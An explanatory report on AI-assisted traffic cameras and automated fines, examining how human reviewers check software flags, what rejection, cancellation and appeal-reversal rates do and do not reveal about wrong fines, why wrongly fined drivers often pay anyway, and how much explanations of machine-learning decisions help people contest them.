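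British police forces have used the cameras on a smaller scale. Acusensus also supplies Devon and Cornwall, where people verify the flags, according to the OECD's *AI Road Cameras in UK and Australia Enforce Traffic Laws, Reduce Offences*. Sussex Police ran AI cameras on one road for four weeks in April and May 2026 and recorded 2,294 offences, 1,823 of them for seatbelts. Police officers reviewed the images, but the force's announcement does not give the number they rejected. In October 2026, a two-week trial in the West Midlands captured almost 19,000 images of suspected offences, according to the West Midlands Combined Authority's *"Belt up and switch off" Mayor issues urgent warning*. Without the number of images rejected, the public cannot tell how often reviewers correct the cameras.

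Leaked figures from Athens show more clearly what reviewers reject. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) reports that a few AI cameras produced about 13,000 flags in April and May 2026. Police managed to review 5,500 of them and approved only 400. They rejected 3,800 speeding cases based on average speed, a method that Greek law did not yet cover, so those were not software errors. The other 1,300 rejected cases mostly involved phones and seatbelts. The software had mistaken dark objects for phones, vaping or changing gear for phone use, dark shirts for missing seatbelts, and empty seats for unbelted passengers. Despite the article's title, officers rejected the empty-seat cases. Even if all 400 approved cases involved phones or seatbelts, officers rejected at least three-quarters of the phone and seatbelt flags they reviewed.

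### What Queensland's auditor found

The Queensland audit is the most detailed official account of how a government oversees these cameras. The state's Auditor-General, Rachel Vagg, found that the transport department had an oversight board for the programme, clear responsibilities for managing its risks and quarterly performance meetings with the vendor. The vendor's contract included targets for the software's accuracy. But the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required for the previous 12 months, and it had no central list of the AI systems it used.

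Vagg criticised the programme's governance more strongly in person than in her report. In the report, published in September, she described the arrangements as well positioned to oversee ethical risks, although the department had yet to confirm that they were adequate. Five weeks later, in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing—Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2* (2025), she told MPs that the department had not established adequate governance arrangements over the system. In its earlier reply to the draft report, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads (2025) welcomed her recognition of its safeguards, noted that the cameras were older than the policy, and accepted her recommendations.

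None of this measures how often a wrong fine gets through. The closest measure is a weekly audit in which the department checks that the software's results agree with the human assessments. This can reveal software errors, but it assumes the human assessments are correct. If the software mistakes a wallet for a phone and the reviewers agree, the audit will count the result as correct. The 114,000 fines also include some that the state later withdrew, which the published statistics do not list separately.

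One MP asked Vagg whether public servants might come to rely too much on such systems. She replied that agencies should keep people in the loop and train them to check what the systems produce. An agency can also test whether the checking works. It could slip pictures known to show no offence, such as an empty seat or a hand holding a wallet, into the reviewers' queue and count how many they wrongly approve. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

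### The 15 percent of wrong seatbelt flags

Australian newspapers often cite an error rate from New South Wales. McCowen (2026), in *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines*, writes that 15 percent of the 85,328 seatbelt offences detected by AI after seatbelt detection began in July 2024 were inaccurate. He also reports that the state scrapped 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5 percent of those issued, because the technology had wrongly flagged drivers. He presents both figures as evidence that the state wrongly accused thousands of people.

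WhichCar instead describes the 15 percent seatbelt figure as the share of AI flags that human reviewers rejected. On that reading, none of those drivers were fined, and the figure is evidence that review was working. Neither article identifies the official data behind the figure, so it can only be attributed to press reports.

The Queensland numbers support WhichCar's reading. Queensland's software produced 24 flags for every fine, so 85,328 would be a surprisingly small number of raw flags for a more populous state. It is more likely the number of cases left after the vendor's staff threw out most of them. The 15 percent rejection rate would then be close to the 17 percent at Queensland's revenue office. If so, the 15 percent is not the error rate of the software, which would be much higher, or of the fines.

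The 8,569 scrapped phone fines are harder to interpret, because they could be mistakes that reviewers missed and the state sent out, or cases that reviewers stopped before they became fines.

### Western Australia's cancelled fines

Western Australia sent warnings from April 2025 and began fining drivers on 8 October. In the first month it issued 31,855 fines for phones, seatbelts and speeding, according to WhichCar. It has since published more about cancelled fines than about flags rejected before a fine was sent. WhichCar reports that by 17 April 2026 the state had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines worth more than A$29 million. Drivers asked for a review of 3,381 of them, and the transport department cancelled 2,043, worth more than A$1 million.

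Critics point out that 60 percent of challenges succeeded. Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* reports that the road safety minister, Reece Whitby, replied that the state had withdrawn less than 4 percent of all seatbelt fines and that the vast majority were accurate. Both percentages are based on the same 2,043 cancellations, and neither measures how often reviewers approve wrong flags.

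Some of the cancelled fines were for real offences. A driver who never wore a seatbelt properly could collect several fines before the first letter arrived, and the department waived the later ones. According to Smy, Whitby told a radio station that the waivers were for such cases. *AI Traffic Fines Set to Net $440m in Driver Fines Across Perth* (Bourke, 2026) reports that the department could not waive these fines automatically, so drivers had to ask. Nobody has published how many of the 2,043 cancellations were of this kind. But the 4 percent leaves out every wrong fine that a driver paid.

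The state's court cases give a better indication of the quality of the evidence. In September 2026 the opposition's road safety spokeswoman said that police prosecutors had abandoned hundreds of disputed cases because there was "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction (Freeman, 2026, *AI Camera Fines Dropped*). She had a political interest in embarrassing the government, but if her account is right, at least two reviewers had approved each of these cases and prosecutors did not expect to win them. The abandoned cases are still a small share of the total, since by November the state had fined 300,000 drivers in 12 months (Cedar News, 2026, *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year*).

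A reviewer may approve a picture that seems to show a phone in someone's hand, but a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. In May 2026 a New South Wales driver's lawyer announced that a court had dismissed his client's A$410 phone fine. *'Unreliable': AI Road Camera Case Thrown Out by Aussie Court* (Cardinal, 2026) reports that the phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel, and that the judge accepted that the prosecution could not prove the driver was touching it. The software and the reviewers had correctly detected a phone but could not tell whether its use was illegal.

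### What the picture leaves out

The same difficulty arises with seatbelts, where most offences are matters of degree. Cameras in New South Wales led to 126,728 seatbelt fines in 2024–25, 88 percent of them for wearing a belt incorrectly, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). A reviewer has to judge from a still picture whether a strap sits properly over a shoulder, which is much harder than noticing that a seat is empty.

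Some facts relevant to a fine do not appear in the photo. According to Switzer, one driver in Western Australia received almost A$20,000 in fines despite having an exemption from wearing a seatbelt. Every reviewer may have been right that the belt was undone. Adding reviewers would not have helped, but checking the owner's record for an exemption might have, if the owner was driving.

A driver can sometimes supply evidence that the human reviewer lacked. *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (Varcoe, 2026) describes a New South Wales man who was fined for holding a sunglasses case that the software had mistaken for a phone. The state dropped the fine after he sent photographs of the case and of the phone holder on his dashboard. The first reviewer had no photograph of the case to compare with the camera's image.

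A second reviewer who looks at the same picture may repeat the first one's mistake. Ben Digance, a driver in South Australia, asked the police to review a A$556 fine because the picture showed his fingers together but, he said, no phone. The reviewers again concluded that he had been using one, according to Taylor, in *Mobile phone detection cameras slammed as drivers in NSW and SA rally*. He may have been holding a phone that is hard to see in the picture. But if the shape of his hand misled the first reviewer, it could easily have misled the next.

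### Why two checks can be little better than one

Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers, 150 of them wrongly, and reviewers approve all 850 correct flags. The share of fines that are wrong then depends on how many of the 150 errors the reviewers catch.

| Wrong flags that reviewers catch | Wrong fines sent | All fines sent | Wrong-fine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 1,000 | 15 percent |
| Half | 75 | 925 | 8.1 percent |
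| 80 percent | 30 | 880 | 3.4 percent |

In the last two rows, the authority could truthfully announce that its reviewers had rejected 75 or 120 wrong flags, but it would still be sending out dozens of wrong fines.

The first reviewer misses 30 of the 150 wrong flags. A second reviewer who also catches 80 percent would let only 6 of those through, reducing the share of fines that are wrong to 0.7 percent, if the two reviewers' errors are independent. That means the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a flag because the first one did.

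Some mistakes are harder to see than others. Suppose 100 of the 150 wrong flags are easy to catch, such as empty seats, and each of the two reviewers catches 95 percent of them. The other 50 are hard, such as wallets held like phones, and each reviewer catches half. Each reviewer still catches 120 of the 150, or 80 percent. But together they miss almost none of the easy flags (5 percent of 5 percent) and a quarter of the hard ones, so about 13 wrong fines go out. If all the mistakes were equally hard to catch, only 6 would go out. The reviewers miss many of the same mistakes even though they work separately.

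If *m* is the chance that a reviewer misses a particular wrong flag, and two equally skilled reviewers work separately, the chance that both miss a wrong flag picked at random is

average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

The variance measures how much the flags differ in difficulty. In the example, the average miss rate is 0.2 and the variance is 0.045, so the chance that both checks miss a wrong flag is 0.2² + 0.045 = 0.085, or about 13 in 150. Multiplying the miss rates gives the right answer only when the variance is zero, that is, when all wrong flags are equally hard to spot.

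The calculation assumes that the reviewers work separately. If the second reviewer knows that the software flagged the case and a colleague approved it, they may defer to those decisions and catch fewer mistakes. In the extreme case, the second reviewer approves whatever the first did, and all 30 wrong fines still go out. Authorities can reduce this risk by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer, or by giving the two reviewers different questions or evidence. In Baltimore, which needed the second approach, one reviewer could have checked the plate while the other checked whether the car had moved between the photographs.

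### Fewer offenders and the same mistakes

The authorities mainly reply that the system works overall, because reviewers throw out doubtful cases and the cameras have changed how people drive. Whitby said in April 2026 that offending had fallen by 80 percent since the warning period began a year earlier, and that the state's rate of issuing fines had halved. In Sussex, offences fell week by week during the trial.

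Western Australia issued about 184,000 fines up to late April: 31,855 in the first month and an average of about 27,700 a month after that. These figures alone do not show that the rate had halved. Whitby may have been comparing recent weeks with the busiest ones, or counting fines per passing car. A fall in phone use would still be a benefit, since distracted drivers kill people.

A fall in violations would raise the share of fines that are wrong, as a fall in speeding does for speed cameras. Suppose a system makes 850 correct flags and 150 wrong ones, and reviewers approve all the correct flags and catch 80 percent of the wrong ones. They would send 880 fines, of which 30, or 3.4 percent, would be wrong. If correct flags fell to 170 while wrong flags stayed at 150, the same reviewers would send 200 fines, of which 30, or 15 percent, would be wrong. An authority that cut its review staff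 because there were fewer offenders could therefore send more wrong fines, since reviewers would have just as many wrong flags to catch.

WhichCar reported in 2026 that the New South Wales transport agency had proposed removing the human check and automating the whole process, from taking the picture to sending the penalty notice, although the proposal had not yet gone to the government. The state issued 126,728 seatbelt fines in 2024–25. If reviewers had rejected 15 percent of the cases they saw, they would have seen about 149,000, and without their check the state would have sent some 22,000 more fines, at A$423 each. If the vendor's check were also removed, the software would need a much stricter threshold, because with Queensland's settings 23 of every 24 drivers it flagged did not receive a fine.

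## Why do so few people appeal, and what does a reversal rate show?

In many places drivers contest fewer than one camera fine in a hundred. School-zone cameras in Hillsborough County, Florida, led to nearly 4,400 fines of $100 between January and July 2025, and drivers contested 46 of them. By 24 July the county had dismissed none of the 46, according to WPTV's *Drivers who appeal new school speed zone camera fines*. David De La Espriella, a client relations director at the camera vendor RedSpeed, said of similarly low figures across Florida, "I think that actually speaks to the effectiveness of the program."

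Drivers at the hearings disagreed. Some had passed a sign that set a limit of 20 miles per hour "when flashing", but the sign had no light. The magistrate told them that state law did not require one, and that he had to uphold their fines although he disliked the law. The other 4,300 or so drivers may have accepted that they were speeding, or they may have decided that a hearing was not worth the trouble, and the figures don't show which.

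### Uptake and reversal rates side by side

Florida's motor vehicle department, FLHSMV, publishes statewide figures in its *School Bus and School Zone Camera Summary Report 2025* (2025) and *Red Light Camera Report for Fiscal Year 2023-2024*. In Britain, independent adjudicators publish their results in London Tribunals' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and, for the rest of England and Wales, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026). Both tribunals cover parking fines as well as camera fines. The number of fines issued in London comes from The Independent's *Drivers in London hit by almost 10 million fines over past year*. The figures for older American programmes come from journalists. NBC 5 obtained four years of results in Dallas, Sudo reported one Chicago hearing officer's estimate, and a Newsday writer sat through a morning of hearings in Suffolk County, New York.

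| Place and type of fine | Period | Issued | Contested | Uptake | Cancelled, of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillsborough County, school zones | Jan–July 2025 | nearly 4,400 | 46 | 1.0% | none |
| Miami-Dade County, school zones | to July 2025 | 252,873 | 2,129 | 0.8% | 25% of 2,129 |
| Florida, red lights | 2023–24 | 1,013,761 | 6,439 | 0.6% | 23% of 5,316 |
| London, all civil traffic fines | 2024–25 | 9,462,185 | 48,484 | 0.5% | 45% of 43,193 |
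| Rest of England, and Wales | 2025–26 | not given | 24,357 | unknown | 42% of 17,181 |
| Dallas, red lights | Oct 2012–May 2016 | not given | 11,653 heard | unknown | 48% of 11,653 |
| Chicago, red lights, one hearing officer | 2014 | not given | not given | unknown | 60–70% |
| Suffolk County, red lights, one morning | Oct 2014 | not given | 25 heard | unknown | 2 of 23 |

Few people appeal wherever figures exist for both notices and appeals, but the rate varies. New York City's 3 percent is several times Florida's rate. In Crestview, a small Florida city, drivers contested 4 of 4,138 red-light notices in 2023–24 and lost all four, according to Get the Coast's *Red light camera violations remain steady in Crestview, raising safety concerns*.

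Reversal rates vary much more, even between neighbours. Aventura, South Miami and Miami-Dade County run school-zone cameras in the same part of Florida under the same state law. Aventura dismissed 2 of 69 contested notices (3 percent), Miami-Dade dismissed a quarter, and South Miami dismissed 33 of 62 (53 percent). South Miami may have worse cameras or signs, or a more generous hearing officer, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

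The reversal rate also depends on whether uncontested appeals are counted. In London, the authority did not contest 11,105 of the 19,625 successful appeals. Excluding those cases lowers the reversal rate from 45 to 27 percent. The same adjustment lowers the rate in the rest of England and Wales from 42 to 19 percent. The London adjudicators complain that authorities often give no reason for backing down, so nobody can say how many of those fines were wrong and how many were merely not worth defending.

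Florida's school-zone totals can't be used to calculate a reversal rate, because local authorities reported 16,957 dismissals but only 3,457 contests. Miami Gardens alone dismissed 14,003 notices, although drivers there had contested only 160. FLHSMV gives no reason for these dismissals, but appeals cannot account for most of them. Florida drivers also contested 10,759 notices from cameras that catch people passing a stopped school bus, but local officials had recorded outcomes for only 367. They had dismissed 309 of those, or 84 percent, a figure that could change greatly once the remaining cases, roughly 10,000, are decided.

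Tribunal figures can also miss most of the corrections. An English driver must first complain to the council and can go to the tribunal only if the council rejects the complaint. In 2024–25 the council in Southend received 3,198 formal complaints about its traffic and parking fines and cancelled 2,151 fines as a result, according to Southend City Council's *Annual parking and enforcement report 2024*. Only 54 drivers went on to the tribunal, where 24 succeeded. So about 99 percent of the cancellations happened before the tribunal stage, which is the stage the national statistics cover.

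### Why an innocent driver pays

A driver who thinks only about money will contest a fine if the chance of winning, multiplied by the fine, exceeds the cost of contesting. Suppose a camera in Baltimore wrongly fines a woman $40, and she has a 90 percent chance of proving it. Contesting would save her $36 on average. If she needs four hours to gather evidence, travel, wait and speak, and values her time at $15 an hour, contesting would cost her $60, so she pays the fine. With the same evidence, contesting would be worthwhile only if the fine were above about $67 or the process took less than two hours and 24 minutes.

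Early-payment discounts make contesting less attractive still. London fines go up to £160, and authorities usually halve them for drivers who pay within 14 days. Let *F* be the full fine, *D* the discounted one, *p* the chance of winning and *c* the cost of contesting. If contesting means losing the discount, it pays only when

*c* + (1 − *p*)*F* < *D*.

With a 90 percent chance of winning, the expected fine after an appeal is £16, so an appeal is worth up to £64 of time and trouble. Without the discount, it would be worth up to £144. With an even chance of winning, the expected fine is £80, the same as the discounted fine, so appealing saves nothing on average even if it takes no time. A driver who took London's 45 percent reversal rate as their own chance would expect to do better by paying. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal notes that some authorities soften this by renewing the discount after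 a driver has appealed.

A hearing fee has a similar effect. Hillsborough County adds $75 for court costs when a driver contests a $100 fine. If the county keeps the fee even when the driver wins, a driver certain to win would save only $25, less than two hours' pay at $15 an hour. If only losers pay the fee, a driver with an even chance of winning would pay $87.50 on average, plus the time spent contesting the fine.

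Some deterrents to appealing are hard to express in money. A driver who reads English poorly needs more time or a helper, and may present the case less well and so be less likely to win. An owner who was not driving may have to pass the fine to someone else. In Florida an owner has 60 days to pay, ask for a hearing or swear an affidavit, which can transfer the liability to another person, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026). A parent may well prefer paying $100 to naming a daughter. Contesting can also go wrong, as it did for Autumn Faleris, who believed that her camera fine from Palm Bay, Florida, had the wrong date and time. She thought she had asked for a hearing, but the state threatened to suspend her licence over an unpaid ticket, according to WOGX's *Driver faces suspension after disputing unpaid school zone ticket in Palm Bay*.

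Some people pay fines that were wrongly issued. In 2025, police in Leesburg, Florida, cancelled 37 speeding fines after learning that pupils at one school went home half an hour earlier than police had assumed, so the lower speed limit had already ended when the drivers were fined for breaking it. Seven of the drivers had already paid $100, according to News 6 (2025). The BBC's *Thousands of drivers paying invalid fines, AA says* reports that the AA, a motoring organisation, found that hundreds of drivers in London had paid invalid fines within 14 days to get the discount. Croydon Council and the City of London dispute the analysis.

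Not everyone follows this calculation. Karen Bowman, a teacher, paid Hillsborough's $75 to contest a $100 fine because she thought the fine was unreasonable. She lost, and then advised others on Facebook, "don't fight these tickets because you're not going to win". Her advice may be sound for drivers with the same complaint about the sign, but a driver who was fined by mistake might follow it too. People decide whether to appeal based on how likely they think they are to win, so a run of lost appeals can discourage drivers with much better cases.

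The calculation is better at predicting that larger fines will draw more appeals. Florida drivers contested 0.5 percent of school-zone fines ($100), 0.6 percent of red-light fines ($158) and 3.5 percent of school-bus fines ($225). In Western Australia, where seatbelt fines averaged about A$540, drivers asked for a review of 6 percent. These rates rise with the fine, but the programmes also differ in many other ways, and drivers may be less sure of the rules about passing a bus.

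Many vehicle owners neither pay nor contest. In 2023–24, nearly 300,000 red-light notices in Florida went unanswered long enough to become formal traffic citations, 46 for every notice that an owner contested. Some owners probably moved and never saw the letter, while others could not pay or hoped the matter would go away. An owner who was wrongly fined loses more by not responding than by paying at once.

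### What a cancelled fine can mean

A hearing officer can cancel a fine for reasons unrelated to the camera. NBC 5 found that Dallas had cancelled 48 percent of contested red-light tickets, with annual rates ranging from 34 to 57 percent. Thelma Jones, one of the city's hearing officers, said the biggest reason was that the owner had sold the car without completing the paperwork. Those tickets went to the wrong person, but a perfect camera would not have prevented the mistake.

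Denver cancelled 37 percent of its camera tickets in 2015, about 84,600 of 229,000, mostly without a hearing. Maass's *High Percentage of Photo Radar/Red Light Tickets Being Dismissed* reports that in about half of these cases the registered owner was not the person in the photograph. Denver accepts a letter saying so and does not require the owner to name the driver, so the ticket lapses. The city also dropped tickets for cars from other states because a certified letter costs $5. In most of these cases someone had broken the law, and Denver chose not to pursue the driver.

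Sometimes a hearing officer disagrees with the police about what deserves a fine. In West Miami, Marcos Martinez dismissed most of the red-light cases contested at a hearing in June 2024. The drivers had made what he called a "Miami right", a slow rolling turn on red (WFSU, 2024). Florida law forbids a camera fine for a right turn on red made in a "careful and prudent manner", but leaves each town to decide what that means, and only 22 of the 38 places with red-light cameras fined drivers for right turns in 2023–24. A driver could therefore have good grounds to contest a turn in one town but not in the next. A bill before the Florida Senate in January 2026 would settle the matter by requiring a complete stop.

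Many fines can also be dismissed at once on a point of law. In 2015 two traffic court judges in Broward County, Florida, dismissed about 24,000 pending red-light cases worth more than $6.3 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Florida Traffic Court Judges Dismiss 24,000 Red-Light Camera Cases* (2015). A law firm had argued that the vendor's employees in Arizona were screening the videos, although only law enforcement could issue violations. In 2026 hearing officers in three Florida counties dismissed school-zone cases because the state had not approved the device, according to WPTV's *Are Florida school speed zone cameras operating illegally*. Neither set of rulings shows whether the drivers had broken the traffic rules.

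The two cancellations in Suffolk County came on the same morning but for different reasons. One man pointed out that the plate on the truck in the video differed from his by one digit, so whoever or whatever read the plate had clearly made a mistake. In the other case, the driver had stopped, but the video did not show whether he stopped before or after the white line. The hearing officer gave him the benefit of the doubt, citing the baseball saying that a tie goes to the runner.

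Robert Sussman, a hearing officer in Chicago, said he threw out most of the red-light tickets contested before him. In the same year, the city's accountants found that under 1 percent of the tickets they reviewed were invalid. Both can be right, because drivers with good evidence are more likely to go to a hearing, and because Sussman also had doubts about the length of the yellow lights.

### What 45 cancellations out of 100 can prove

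Suppose a city issues 10,000 fines, drivers contest 100, and the hearing officer cancels 45. Even if the officer decided all 100 cases correctly, the share of the 10,000 fines that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.45 to 99.45 percent. If all 9,900 uncontested fines were right, only the 45 canceled fines were wrong, but if all 9,900 were wrong and the drivers paid anyway, the total is 9,945.

If *u* is the appeal uptake and *r* the reversal rate, the wrong-fine share lies between

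*ur* and *ur* + (1 − *u*).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *u*, the share of fines that nobody contested. Doubling appeals from 100 to 200 would narrow the gap only from 99 to 98 percentage points. The reversal rate shifts both limits slightly but does not change the gap. The true error rate could also fall outside these limits, because some cancellations reflect leniency or a legal technicality, and some upheld fines are wrong.

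Nobody believes that 99 percent of camera fines are wrong, but the reason for doubting it comes from what people know about cameras and drivers. Appeals do not rule it out. They do not even separate plausible cases. Here are two imaginary programmes whose hearing officers always decide correctly:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Fines issued | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong fines | 100 | 1,000 |
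| Wrongly fined drivers who contest | 30 | 30 |
| Rightly fined drivers who contest | 30 | 30 |
| Fines cancelled | 30 | 30 |

Both cities would report an uptake of 0.6 percent and a reversal rate of 50 percent, but City B has ten times as many wrong fines. The rates match because 30 percent of wrongly fined drivers contest in City A and only 3 percent in City B. Drivers in City B may contest less because the city charges for hearings or offers a discount for paying quickly. Neither city can see this in its own records, which don't distinguish wrongly fined drivers who pay from guilty ones.

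People on both sides of the argument treat one of the limits, or a figure near it, as an estimate. Mr Mustard (2026), the pen name of a London campaigner against parking fines, notes that drivers win 45 percent of appeals and calculates that, if this is representative of all fines, four million of the year's 9.5 million should have been overturned. But the one in 200 who appeal are self-selected, and the authority chose not to defend many of the fines they contest. At the other end, Western Australia's road safety minister answered critics with the share of all seatbelt fines that the state had withdrawn.

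Changes in the reversal rate are just as hard to interpret. London Councils, which represents the boroughs, said that the share of appeals drivers won fell from 54.9 percent in 2023–24 to 49.4 percent in 2024–25, and called this a "significant improvement by boroughs" in their evidence and their handling of complaints. The tribunal's report gives a somewhat lower share for the later year. The boroughs may have improved, but the number of appeals also rose by more than 13 percent, and if the extra appellants had weaker cases, the rate would have fallen without any change in the quality of the fines.

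A random audit avoids the problem because the auditor chooses the fines, whether or not the drivers complained. If an auditor drew 400 of the 10,000 fines at random and found 12 wrong, the estimate would be 3 percent, with a usual margin of error of about 2 to 5 percent. The outside audit that found more than 10 percent of Baltimore's tickets wrong is the best-known check of issued tickets, though its reliability depends on how the auditors chose their sample. An auditor can also miss a wrong fine, because the file will not always show that the car had been sold or that its plate had been copied. Asking the owners in the sample for their side would catch some of these cases.

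Appeals are still worth counting. A cluster of appeals about one camera can reveal a system-wide fault, and each successful appeal corrects at least one fine.

### Who bears the cost of not contesting

The best evidence on what happens to people who leave a fine unpaid comes from Chicago. Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, analysed tickets from 438 cameras between 2016 and 2019, focusing on the 2.7 million issued to city residents. They measured who ended up paying more than the original fine, but not how many tickets were wrong or how many drivers contested them.

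A red-light ticket in Chicago cost $100 and a speeding ticket $35 or $100, depending on the speed. Late payment could double the fine, and the city could add charges for clamping or towing the car. Low-income residents incurred such fees on 46 percent of their tickets, and upper-income residents on 17 percent. Among tickets that people eventually paid, the shares were 34 and 16 percent. If each fee doubled a $100 fine, the average paid ticket would have cost a low-income resident $134 and an upper-income resident $116.

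The fines also fell unevenly to begin with. Households in majority-Black neighbourhoods received the most tickets, followed by households in majority-Latino neighbourhoods, even after Sutton and Tilahun allowed for income, nearby cameras and the type of road. In some areas, payments over the four years exceeded 1 percent of a year's household income, compared with a city average of about 0.37 percent. People in majority-Black and low-income neighbourhoods were much less likely to pay a ticket once fees had built up. Daira Brooks, a Chicago driver, had eight or nine tickets that doubled through late fees. She paid the first to get a clamp off her car and went on a payment plan for the rest, according to PBS's *Why automated speed cameras disproportionately affect Black and brown drivers*.

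An hourly worker may lose a whole shift's pay to contest a ticket, while a salaried worker can attend an online hearing from the office. This can discourage low-paid drivers from contesting, although in theory they should do so more often because an hour of their time costs less. Jack Wallace took time off work to contest a $75 ticket in Dallas and lost. Someone without $100 to spare also can't take the cheaper option of paying at once, so the deadline passes and the mistaken fine grows.

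Sutton and Tilahun recommended that the city cap late fees, stop doubling fines and scale them to people's ability to pay. They did not recommend abolishing the cameras, which they estimated had reduced crashes causing death or severe injury by 15 percent. According to Streetsblog Chicago's *UIC study* (2022), the city said that low-income residents would soon get a 50 percent discount on tickets. The discount would make wrong fines less damaging but also give drivers less reason to contest them. If a driver has a 90 percent chance of overturning a $100 ticket, the expected saving from an appeal is $90. That is more than the value of the four hours an appeal takes, which is $60 at $15 an hour. At half price the expected saving falls to $45, so the same driver would do better to pay the ticket. The city would then learn of fewer of its mistakes unless it looked for them in other ways.

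### Do easier appeals help, and do they invite baseless ones?

An authority can make a fine more worthwhile to contest by making appeals cheaper. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal charges nothing to appeal, and nearly 95 percent of appellants do everything online. In 2025–26 its adjudicators decided 13,232 cases on written evidence and 3,297 after hearings, all held by telephone or video. It closed 72 percent of cases within 28 days. If a driver can upload a photograph in half an hour instead of spending four hours at a court, contesting costs $7.50 in time at $15 an hour, which makes the $40 fine worth contesting for the innocent driver. Florida's Senate bill would also allow virtual hearings for camera fines.

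It is less clear whether this leads more people to contest. Drivers in New York City, which offers online hearings and no early-payment discount, contest at about five times the rate of drivers in Florida. But London's tribunal is also free and decides most appeals without a hearing, yet only one fine in 200 reaches it. The half-price offer may deter drivers there, or councils may have settled many disputes before the tribunal stage. The places differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the procedure. A city could measure it by sending a simpler form with the notice to randomly chosen drivers and comparing how many of them contest with how many other drivers do.

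The main objection is that cheap appeals attract people who have no case. Some drivers do try to escape penalties. Denver's supervisor said that drivers hid their faces behind sun visors or a raised hand, and that some wore masks at Halloween. London's adjudicators report that appellants now cite cases that AI tools have invented. In one appeal, five of the seven cases cited did not exist and the other two were irrelevant. These appeals take up adjudicators' time, and London's backlog was longer in 2024–25 than in earlier years.

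But an appeal can be reasonable and still fail. Of the appeals that the Traffic Penalty Tribunal's adjudicators either allowed or refused, they refused 58 percent. The chief adjudicator, Caroline Hamilton, writes that motorists often incur penalties through misinformation or error rather than disregard for the rules. A driver who misread a confusing sign has a real grievance, even though the adjudicator cannot consider mitigating circumstances.

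Costs orders are a better measure of abuse. Both tribunals can order a party to pay the other side's costs for frivolous, vexatious or wholly unreasonable conduct. Outside London, authorities applied for no such orders in 2025–26 and four the year before. In London they won 74, about one for every 580 appeals decided, while appellants won 46 against the authorities. Authorities may not apply in every deserving case, so these figures are a minimum, but there is no sign that free appeals have led to many abusive ones.

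Authorities can also discourage weak appeals without charging for strong ones, by helping people judge how good their case is. In Suffolk County the hearing officer began by explaining which excuses would not work, and a handful of people left, presumably to pay. Drivers in England and Wales can watch the council's video and then withdraw, or look up past rulings on a free website that the adjudicators run.

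An early-payment discount also discourages weak appeals, but it deters people based on what they can prove. When quick payment halves the fine, an appeal makes financial sense only for someone with a better than even chance of winning. That excludes most guilty drivers, as intended. It can also exclude innocent owners whose number plates criminals have copied. London's adjudicators say these owners often have no evidence except the reference number of a police report, which neither the council nor the adjudicator can open.

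## What must a sanctioned person be told, and what does the law guarantee?

The authority holds most of the evidence about a camera fine, so an owner's chances of overturning the fine depend heavily on what the authority discloses.

An owner can use the details and pictures on a New York notice to see whether the plate and the car are theirs, and may be able to check the speed from the timed photographs. A video may show that the car was standing still, as one did in Baltimore. The calibration certificate, which the owner may have to request separately, shows that the radar passed its last laboratory test.

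None of this helps if the authority's computers had the wrong information about the road. On Interstate 25 in Colorado, a photograph of a car at its true speed looked the same whether or not the lower limit had taken effect. In England, the hidden fault was a delay between a motorway's signs and its cameras. A driver might remember a higher limit on the sign, but would have only that memory as evidence against an official record. A calibration certificate doesn't help, because a radar can measure 58 miles per hour correctly while the software compares it with the wrong limit.

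Drivers know how they drove, and the photographs record part of it, but the limit, the zone boundaries and the software settings are in files that drivers never see and would rarely think to request. A notice could give them some of this information by stating the limit the camera applied, the order that set it and the date it took effect. A driver who remembered a sign showing a different limit would then have something specific to check.

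### Why an explanation may not overturn a decision

When a machine-learning model makes the decision, the usual proposal is to explain its output to the person affected. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this is not enough, and they start by separating three decisions that are easy to confuse. Consider a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay:

- The decision that fits the facts is to lend if this applicant would in fact repay.
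- The decision that fits the evidence is to lend if people with the applicant's true details are likely enough to repay: *d*(*x*) = 1 when *p*(*x*) > *τ*. Here *x* is the applicant's details, *p* the true chance of repayment for such people, and *τ* the threshold that the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision uses the model's estimate of that chance and whatever details the bank has on file, which may be wrong.

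They call a decision "normatively contestable" if it differs from the one that fits the facts, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from the one that fits the evidence. In both cases the bank should reverse the decision by its own standards, so no one has to persuade it to adopt new ones.

One of their counterexamples, adapted here to loans, shows how an explanation can reveal a real error without helping the person who receives it. Suppose each applicant has a score *x* between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve applicants who score above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates that chance as 2*x* for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* for the rest, so it approves people who score between 0.25 and 0.75 and refuses everyone else. It refuses a woman with a score of 0.2, and the bank explains that it would have approved her at 0.26.

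She objects that two such similar people should get the same answer. She is right, but both should have been refused, so the model's mistake was about the person at 0.26. The explanation proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for two other popular methods, LIME and anchors. LIME estimates how strongly each detail pushed the score up or down, and anchors finds a set of details that is enough to determine the result.

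Overlooked information is the strongest of the kinds of evidence they think should reverse a decision, because it can bring the decision closer to the facts. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce drafts or a version history that the software never considered. The driver who photographed his sunglasses case also supplied overlooked information.

Equally accurate models can also disagree, which could matter for cameras that use AI to spot phones. Suppose an authority trains 100 detectors by the same method, all about equally accurate, and 70 of them detect a phone in a driver's picture while 30 do not. At least 30 detectors are wrong, whether or not the picture shows a phone. If the authority had picked its detector at random, it would have had at least a 30 percent chance of picking one that was wrong about this driver. The driver would have a strong reason to ask for another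 look. If all 100 agreed, that minimum would fall to zero, but they could still all have mistaken the same wallet for a phone.

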